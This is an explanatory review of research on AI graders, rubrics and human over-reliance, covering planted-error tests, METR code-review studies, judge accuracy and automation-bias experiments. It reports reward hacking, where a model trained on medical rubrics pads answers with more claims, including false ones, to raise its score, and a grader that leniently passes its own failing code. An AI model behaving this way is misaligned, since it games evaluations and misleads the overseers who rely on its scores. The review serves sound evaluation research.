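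The program picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it flagged about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It did particularly well on wrong doses, fabricated evidence and additional diagnoses, three of the types that rubrics handle badly.

However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, because the originals could contain errors. Suppose, in the worst case, that every flag on an original was false. Among 1,000 answers of which 200 had a serious error, the program would flag about 155 of the flawed answers for that error and 442 of the sound ones. A person would have to check roughly 600 answers, and three-quarters of them would be sound.

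That could still be worthwhile for medical advice, because each flag points to a particular claim, and a pharmacist can check a dose faster than a whole answer. The extra work for reviewers would depend on how quickly they could dismiss the false flags, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Code that passes its tests

Planted medical errors can't show whether the problem extends to other kinds of work. Software is a useful comparison because programmers routinely use automatic tests that run a program and compare its output with the expected result. These tests use no language model, and their verdicts are usually more repeatable than an AI grader's. But like a rubric, a set of tests checks only what the people who wrote it chose to include.

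METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares such tests with human review in a small study. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent's code passed all the relevant tests in 38% of attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to go into the project unchanged.

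All four submissions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One didn't correctly implement the main function, even though it had passed every test. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers weren't the people who ran the projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improves on both counts. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes to three well-known projects. Most of these changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real programming problems.

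The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of those, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change is bad. To allow for this, METR divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Averaged across five models, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate.

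Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions, so the result isn't a rate of uncovered serious errors. Others concerned code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which is closer to the overdose in the fever answer. METR also gave the models a single attempt with no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current systems.

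Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR looked for this problem in 27 programming issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. The maintainers' objections are therefore better evidence of what the tests leave out than of tests in general being too lenient.

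### Training a model to satisfy the rubric

In the medical and software tests, the writer didn't learn from the rubric or the tests used to judge its work. But developers also use rubric scores to train models, which can make a rubric's omissions matter more. This training doesn't reward a model for improving a quality that the rubric ignores, and may make that quality worse if doing so raises the score elsewhere.

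In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score well on medical rubrics. They then had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it, they preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%.

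On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the rubrics reward as an explanation. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for avoiding a fault or for being verifiably correct. A model can therefore collect points by adding material, and will lose few if some of it is false. Wrong verdicts during training don't seem to be the main explanation, since the model that graded the answers during this training run agreed with the majority of the three judges on about 92% of verdicts in an earlier check.

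Rubrics written by people also mostly reward including something, though to a lesser degree. On HealthBench, such criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. The trained model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

The evidence has some limits. The judges without the rubric were also language models, and their dislike of long answers may have affected their overall preference. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each main setup, and they describe the link between the rubrics' balance and the loss of quality as a correlation. The same method did less damage in science, but judges without the rubric still preferred the trained model's answers on only 37.6% of prompts.

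If the explanation is right, coverage can fall during training even though the rubric stays the same, because the errors it covers become rarer while the others remain or multiply. A planted-error test on ordinary answers would miss this change, so a developer who trains a model on a rubric would need to examine the trained model's own mistakes. A milder version of the problem may arise when a program sends work back for revision until every criterion passes.

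## Measurements of the verdicts: how often each is right and how independent they are

An AI grader may check each criterion separately or repeat one impression on every line, and researchers can test which it does.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues studied this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions people had asked chatbots. Four AI graders compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, the grader chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", under instructions not to mix the criteria. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale.

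Feuer and colleagues first asked whether the overall verdict followed from the other five. They turned the verdicts into numbers and fitted the equation

overall = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × correctness + *b*₂ × completeness + … + *b*₅ × style + error,

along with a version that also included squares and products of the criterion scores. The better-fitting version accounts for some share of the variation in overall verdicts. The table gives the rest.

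| Grader | Variation in overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. The instructions invited the grader to reweigh the criteria for each question, and an equation with fixed weights counts any reweighing as unexplained variation. The researchers' program also couldn't read 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts, depending on the set-up, and recorded those as "no preference". All four graders are now old, and Feuer and colleagues studied only one benchmark.

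The result matters most when a grader writes its own conclusion under the table, because a sentence such as "Overall, this is ready to publish" might not follow from the verdicts. It matters less when a program such as Autorubric calculates the total from the verdicts, since the total then has to follow from them.

### One impression or several

The second test compared the criteria with one another. For most pairs, the rank correlation was above 0.93, where 1 would mean that both criteria ranked everything in the same order. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because five supposedly distinct qualities behave almost like one.

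But a careful grader could also produce high correlations, because the models in that comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers would be worse in nearly every respect. To show that a grader's judgement on one criterion influenced its judgement on another, a researcher first has to control for real differences in quality.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in AI marking of student essays. Twelve AI graders marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies, and most of them also marked 1,400 essays in English. A statistical model estimated each essay's quality and each grader's severity, then predicted every mark from those estimates. The halo effect appears when the differences between actual and predicted marks are correlated across competencies, as when a grader gives an essay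 higher marks than predicted for both grammar and argument.

The AI graders showed halo. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they had at least as much of it as trained human raters, but the two groups graded different exams. A second comparison, on the same exams, reversed that result, and no AI grader showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The evidence therefore shows that factor collapse occurs in AI graders, but not that it is worse in them than in people.

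Asking for each mark in a separate request cut the halo by half. That would help, but the verdicts could still be far from independent. If the errors in twelve verdicts correlated at 0.6, the verdicts would be worth about 1.6 independent ones by the formula given earlier, and halving the correlation would raise that to 2.8.

Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring the criteria in separate requests. The scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the models stayed about the same. A verdict on style can therefore depend on whether the grader also scores correctness in the same request.

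### How often a single verdict is right

Verdicts could be independent of one another and still be wrong. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests single verdicts on whether a model's answer followed instructions. Each of its 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a real answer and one criterion that a person wrote or checked.

Pan and colleagues used models to label the items because labelling so many by hand would have been slow. Four graders first went through each complete checklist, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed. The same graders then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, two other graders, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 criteria on which those two agreed became the hard set. Two people checked a sample of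 160 labels and agreed with 85% of them.

The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the grader passes a criterion that the answer meets, and how often it fails one that the answer doesn't meet. Tossing a coin would score 50%.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
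| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

The score for o3 is inflated because o3 was also used to help determine which verdicts counted as correct. The hard set also excludes every criterion that was uncontroversial among the first four graders, so these figures apply to disputed lines of a table rather than typical ones. On the easy set, GPT-4o scored 84.4%.

For a reader of clean reports, the important rate is how often the grader catches a failure, and a low rate can be hard to see from balanced accuracy alone. A lenient grader with a balanced accuracy of 55.7% that passed 90% of the criteria that were met would catch only 21% of those that weren't.

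Most graders did worse than their own average on five kinds of criteria: staying within a topic, following a format, meeting a general standard of quality, completing the task and keeping up a persona. Most of these are vague, except format, which Pan and colleagues suggest checking with ordinary software. Weaknesses also varied by grader. When judging whether items appeared in the required order, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right 94.7% of the time.

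In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used more ordinary criteria and newer graders. They tested three of this year's cheaper models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The verdicts matched the human label on 70% to 80% of a sample of HealthBench criteria and on 76% to 79% of criteria for chemistry exam answers. At 78% agreement, human markers would dispute two or three verdicts in a table of twelve. Sometimes the humans would be wrong, particularly in chemistry, where each label came from a teaching assistant.

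Criteria that a program can check avoid that doubt. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve graders on IFEval, a benchmark made up of such criteria, and each grader was right on 81% to 91% of its verdicts. On a coding benchmark, where the grader had to say whether a piece of code would pass a given test, accuracy ranged from 46% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 97% for GPT-5.

Even GPT-5, at 97%, was weaker at grading its own code. It was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Since no rate can exceed 100%, it must have wrongly passed at most about 5% of the unrelated models' failing code. A developer who tested GPT-5 only on other models' code would have judged it an excellent grader and missed this weakness.

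An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, three language models rated chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 collection on scales with several levels, and matched the human rating exactly in 39% to 55% of cases. A fixed prediction that ignored the reply would have matched it in 60%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates a related shortcut, predicting the likely verdict from the wording of a criterion without seeing the answer.

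### Reliable and unreliable lines in the same table

As the chemistry exam described earlier showed, a grader can be reliable on one line of a table and unreliable on the next.

Abreu, Stari and Martí (2026) describe a similar unevenness in a university physics course in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports*. They give practical guidance but no agreement figures for each item. In their experience, a teacher can accept ChatGPT's comments on a report's objectives after a general look, but needs to check its comments on data analysis much more closely because these depend on calculations, units and graphs.

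Some errors can arise before grading, when software that extracts text from a PDF loses a minus sign or an axis label. The grader may then comment plausibly on a graph it never properly received. A pass on "graph supports the conclusion" looks the same as a pass on "states the objectives". Abreu and colleagues recommend that the grader cite the report for every score and state when it can't read the evidence. The citations would also let a teacher check each verdict faster.

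### Second opinions from other models

If one grader's verdict is doubtful, an obvious remedy is to ask another. The benefit depends on whether the second grader makes different mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared their three language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Despite this difference in design, the language models usually repeated the errors that each decision model had made most confidently. For Jev's errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider's, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

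The human raters had each benchmark's original instructions, while the graders had criteria that the researchers had rewritten, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that differed from the raters'. Either way, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a human expert would agree. Sending a decision model's least certain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose which verdicts to send.

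Agreement among graders can still be informative. Pan and colleagues had people label 506 verdicts. When four graders from several model families agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When the four were split, the majority was right 69.5% of the time. Those criteria concerned explicit instructions, which leave less room for the models to share a reading that people would reject. Reviewers can use split votes to decide which lines to check first.

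Graders also differ in how strict they are. Pan and colleagues gave one set of answers to three graders, each reading the whole checklist at once without reasoning first. GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met, and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the graders took one criterion at a time and reasoned before each verdict, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%.

GPT-4.1 was also more accurate when it graded one criterion per request (82.2%) than when it graded the whole checklist at once (70.4%). In both cases it reasoned before giving its verdict. The test exaggerates this gain because it contains only criteria on which graders had disagreed when they read the whole checklist. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their comparison with both request formats, and their main conclusions didn't change.

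### Rubrics that models write for themselves

People wrote most of the criteria in the studies above. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that had to write their own. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a known human preference. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task after reading the instruction but not the answers. Graders then chose the better answer using no rubric, their own rubric, or the annotators' rubric.

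| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven models tested, replacing the model's rubric with the human one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. The benchmark over-represents pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some graders did worse than chance without a rubric. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

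Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinated". That is a little harsh, because the annotators kept their lists short and a model could add a sensible item they had left out. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it went from 4 rubrics to 32. Using eight human criteria instead of two raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

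One case shows how a model-written checklist can reverse a judgement. A user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL, a standard query language, to the format used by the database MongoDB in "all the cases". No program can realistically do that. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so and to state which queries it would support. The model-written rubric required the code to handle all cases and added other requirements, such as a particular software library.

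Answer A was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. It passed the model's checklist, but the humans rejected it for "misleading completeness". Answer B explained that the full task was infeasible and offered working code for a subset. The humans accepted it, but it failed the model's checklist for being incomplete.

In another case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, while the model's rubric gave credit for assuming 3% and doing the arithmetic correctly. In both cases the model's checklist was written as if the request made sense, so an answer that pointed out the request's flaws looked like a failure to complete it.

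Even with a human rubric, accuracy levelled off at about 85%. In one programming task, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader noted that answer B didn't provide one, but chose B anyway for its better diagnosis. Like the overall verdicts that Feuer and colleagues studied, this choice didn't follow from the grader's own findings.

### Edits that pass validation

After clarifying or tightening a rubric's criteria, a careful team has the grader regrade a standard set of examples and confirms that it still agrees with the known answers. *When Rubrics Backfire* shows that this check can miss serious damage caused by the edit.

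The paper describes "rubric-induced preference drift", in which an edit to the rubric shifts the grader's preferences in a consistent direction on one kind of work while leaving benchmark results intact. The edits look natural and keep the same criteria. Across several datasets and models, they reduced accuracy in the affected domain by up to 27.9%, which is a worst case rather than the expected effect of an edit.

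Suppose someone changes the fever rubric's "Uses plain, calm language" to "Uses plain, calm language that avoids worrying the parent". The verdicts might stay the same on questions about colds and grazed knees, but the grader might begin to favour answers that play down the danger when the question is about meningitis. If the validation set contained few emergencies, its average would barely change, so a team should test an edit separately on each kind of work it grades.

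The drift can also spread. When developers used the affected grader's preferences to train other models, those models acquired the same bias.

Replacing the grader can have a similar effect, even without an edit. In Sunkavalli's study, moving to a newer model from the same provider shifted essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts tested.

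### When rubrics improve grading

Some graders, however, score very consistently when given a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) used a leading model once per exam to turn the questions, official answers and point values into a rubric. Small, cheap models then gave the same answers the same scores as the most expensive models did. The choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the graders didn't favour long answers or answers from their own model family. Without the rubric, scores were higher and the graders agreed less.

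This is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy, since graders can agree on a wrong verdict. But the study also found that nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer. As with the fact-filled rubrics that Farrow and colleagues tested, the grader only has to compare two texts rather than work out the answer itself.

A rubric without such content can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, from 55.6% to 42.9%. The human rubrics in RubricBench helped a great deal even though they contained no official answers, apparently because the people who wrote them had worked out what each request required. In both successful cases, someone had done the difficult reasoning before the grader saw the work.

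Some kinds of quality may be hard to break into checklist items. A lawyer, for example, may be able to tell which of two contracts is better without being able to list the reasons in advance. Chen and colleagues also cite JudgmentBench, a test on legal work, which compared two ways of recovering a known quality ranking. Comparing documents in pairs gave a rank correlation of 0.908 with the true order, while scoring them against rubrics gave 0.150.

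## Experiments with people who check AI verdicts

A wrong verdict, or an error that no item in the report covers, does little harm if the reader catches it. The first experiments on how often people catch such mistakes took place in flight simulators, long before anyone used a language model as a grader.

### Computers in the cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic simulator, half of them with the computer's help. Those without it performed better.

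In a similar experiment described in *Automation*, people with the aid did modestly better than those without it when it worked, but made errors of omission when it failed to flag a problem. The paper attributes these errors to the aid rather than to a general tendency to complacency, because people without the aid faced exactly the same events. A reviewer whose AI grader reports no failures is in much the same position as a student whose computer has flagged no problem.

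Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such lapses to how people divide their attention. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. People were prioritising among tasks more than they were being credulous. This suggests that an experiment in which people review one item at a time, with nothing else to do, could understate the problem in an office where someone has fifty reports to sign off by evening.

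A person may follow a wrong aid because they never look at the evidence, because they look but explain away whatever contradicts the aid, or because they look at the contradiction without taking it in. Making the evidence easier to reach helps only with the first of these.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions.

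### A verdict on every claim

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested an assistant whose output looks much like an itemised report. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The participants came from an online pool that the team hadn't selected for fact-checking skill.

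The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for the job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on every claim and on the whole sentence. One false claim made the sentence inaccurate, so each claim worked like a criterion that had to be met. The team ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

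In a sample report in the paper, the assistant lists two claims about strawberries, that they are a source of vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day. It marks both accurate, with an overall confidence of 95%. For the second claim, it cites a daily requirement of 40 mg and a vitamin C content of 58.8 mg per 100 g. But it also quotes another source that gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, and at the bottom of that range 100 g would supply only an eighth of the requirement. Someone who reads only the verdicts would miss this discrepancy, which might raise doubts about the second claim.

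The main experiment had ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help. Eight saw different selections from the assistant's output: search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Jain and colleagues then looked at the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or less. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 87.7% of the full set.

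The table shows how often people were right on those 280 sentences. The bottom-right figure is an estimate calculated from the other two in its row and the assistant's accuracy.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

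The fuller report raised accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when the assistant was wrong, so the overall gain was small and not statistically significant. Quotations without verdicts helped less when the assistant was right but did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance in three groups. Two saw the reasoning and verdicts, one with a confidence score and one without, and the third saw the overall verdict with a confidence score. The group that saw only the overall verdict also did worse than the unaided group when the assistant was wrong, but that difference could have been due to chance.

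The tutorial told participants that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes. Above each report was a warning that it could be misleading, and each verdict was labelled "predicted", with a note that it could be incorrect. These warnings weren't enough. They may have helped, but there was no group without them for comparison.

The result depends heavily on the choice of sentences. The 280 make up about one in seven of the full set, and they are the ones on which the assistant's verdict was least useful. If the accuracy rates in the table applied to the full set, the fuller report would beat quotations alone whenever the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. The rates probably don't carry over exactly, because easier sentences are easier for people too. But the general pattern is consistent with another of the paper's results, that some other forms of help did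 better than quotations alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident. A table of verdicts from a good grader may therefore help people on most lines and mislead them on the few doubtful ones.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues used this difference by accepting the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and asking people about the rest. When unaided people decided those sentences by majority vote, the combination was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences. When people saw search results and quotations but no verdicts, it was right on 91.3%. The assistant alone was right on 87.7%, so the best combination got about 70 more sentences right.

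*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments. On average, people and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI at the task. Sending people only the doubtful sentences deliberately creates that situation.

The extra two points from the quotations are less certain. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study and the 91.3% from a later round that was open to earlier participants. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may therefore explain the gain. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to inflate it.

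With practice, unaided people improved from 75.1% correct on the full set in the first round to 82.7% in the final round. Combining their majority votes with the assistant's confident verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. Adding quotations gave 90.5%, so the quotations no longer made a clear difference.

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the full report with a confidence score made people less accurate. Those who saw it were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for unaided people. This makes sense, since the better a reviewer is than the grader, the more accuracy she loses when its verdict sways her. Without the confidence score, the full report made no significant difference to accuracy.

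If an organisation tests a report format on new reviewers, the results may no longer hold for the same reviewers a few months later. Across the full set, people with help still did better than people without it, but worse than the assistant alone.

### Twenty minutes of checking

People may follow wrong verdicts because they spend too little time on them. In the second of two studies, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 difficult questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, GPT-4 chose one of two possible answers and explained why. It was right on 75% of the questions, but the participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

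For each question, participants first recorded how likely each answer seemed. They then read GPT-4's answer and adjusted their estimates. After that, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Their screens were recorded during the research, and they were not allowed to use AI tools. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer and marked by priority.

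The list didn't improve accuracy. People with it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

Scores also varied little from person to person. Among people without the list, the standard deviation was 0.04, whereas it would have been about 0.06 if each of the 48 answers had been an independent draw with a 74% chance of being correct. One would expect this smaller spread if most people usually ended up with GPT-4's answer.

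Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that seeing GPT-4's answer moved the accuracy of both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own.

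More worryingly, people were surer of GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. The research still helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. People may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the argument for it.

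One of the Lojban questions shows how that could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed by only one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. The first two points on GPT-4's list were to look up those two words, which would mostly settle the question. The next two were to check the translations of "At the funeral, I" and "can only", which were the same in both options. A participant who checked those and found that GPT-4 had them right would have learned nothing about which option was better, but might well have been more impressed with GPT-4.

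Passes in an itemised report can have the same effect. A reader who confirms that the fever answer warns against aspirin and suggests fluids has good evidence that the grader judged those lines correctly, but no evidence about the dose.

Recchia and colleagues offer three reasons why the list failed. It may have divided people's attention between its points and their own ideas. Many of the points were poor, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. And the topics may have been too specialised for people to learn enough from 20 minutes of reading. The poor quality of the points limits how far the result applies to checklists written by experts.

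The study ran in two waves, and the list seemed to lower scores only in the first. Among the 67 people in that wave, those with the list scored 72% and those without it scored 74%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 39 people in the second wave, those with the list scored 75% and those without it scored 74%.

In the first wave, people who reached an answer early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking GPT-4's other claims. In the second, they could stop, or continue past 20 minutes, though few did. The second wave also paid $15 for each correct answer on top of the basic fee. These changes may have encouraged better research in both groups. But the second wave was small enough to miss a modest effect, and Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the separate comparisons as tests of their main hypotheses, so it would be unwise to conclude that lists do harm or that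 payment prevents it. People's confidence in wrong answers rose even with the payment.

### The cost of checking

A different explanation treats over-reliance as a sensible economy. Checking takes effort, and most of the time it finds nothing. In its simplest form, checking a verdict is worthwhile if

*q* × *s* × *V* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *s* is the chance that checking would reveal this, *V* is the value of finding out, and *C* is the cost of the check.

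In the office described earlier, 12.6% of the work with clean reports contains a serious error. If a careful reading catches 70% of those errors, a reviewer will find one in about every 11 pieces she reads. At 20 minutes a piece, that is nearly four hours per error found. If the report cited the exact passage behind each verdict, and this cut the reading to 5 minutes without making it less thorough, finding each error would take about an hour. Four hours is a short time to spend finding a tenfold overdose, but the reviewer does the reading and the patient gets the benefit. That will lead to rubber-stamping even among people who understand the odds perfectly.

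Jain and colleagues attribute the idea that over-reliance is a rational trade-off partly to a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. They also cite it for the finding that larger payments for good performance reduce over-reliance. On this account, an explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to check, but one that only makes the answer more convincing may lower the reader's estimate of *q*.

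Relying on an AI's explanation is tempting because it takes less time than reading the evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Those without help were right 59% of the time. Those who read an explanation from ChatGPT, which included a verdict on whether the claim was true, were right 74% of the time, and those who read ten Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time. Participants took a minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

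When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for those with the passages. The overall average obscures this difference. Each group made only about 70 of these judgements, and the model was GPT-3.5, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken as current.

A newer experiment found no such effect. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI system's prediction of whether each claim was true and how certain the system was, as a percentage. Half of the predictions were wrong. People could use the prediction or decide that the claim needed more research. One group saw nothing further from the AI, a second also saw reasons for the prediction, and a third saw reasons why the AI was more or less certain. Everyone could open two pieces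 of evidence with a click.

The last two columns of this table come from applying the signal detection formulas given earlier to the published percentages. "Declined" means the person chose more research.

| Shown with the prediction | Wrong predictions declined | Right predictions declined | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 64.5% | 27.2% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Certainty and reasons for the prediction | 60.5% | 23.9% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
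| Certainty and reasons for the uncertainty | 67.9% | 28.6% | 1.03 | 0.05 |

The explanations made almost no difference to people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw reasons for the prediction accepted both right and wrong predictions slightly more often, but Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in acceptance between the groups. A study of this size could have missed a rise of a few points in the acceptance of wrong predictions.

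People did open less of the evidence when they saw an explanation. Of those who saw none, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Reading less seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the key parts of the evidence and people could compare the explanation with the evidence. Some participants wrote that they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation. Warren and colleagues raise the concern that reading less might do more harm if the evidence were longer than two short documents or the explanation quoted selectively.

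The researchers also point out that people opened far more evidence than in earlier experiments, where only 10% to 28% followed links to outside sources. The evidence in their study was on the same screen, which fits the explanation that people check more when checking takes less effort. The task may also have encouraged people to open the evidence. In early trials, people read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction.

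The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to. ChatGPT's explanations most clearly reduced people's accuracy when shown without the passages. When Si and colleagues showed both, people were right 43% of the time on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, which wasn't significantly different from the 54% with passages alone. In the newer experiment, every group had the evidence. Every group also saw the AI's prediction, so the comparison measures the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict, not the effect of the verdict itself.

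Some results don't fit well with the idea that people accept AI verdicts to avoid the effort of checking them. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among people working without the assistant, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than those who worked unaided. A target of 80% may be a weak incentive for someone who expects to score 70%. Even so, all nine forms of help made people slower, so they weren't simply using the assistant to avoid work.

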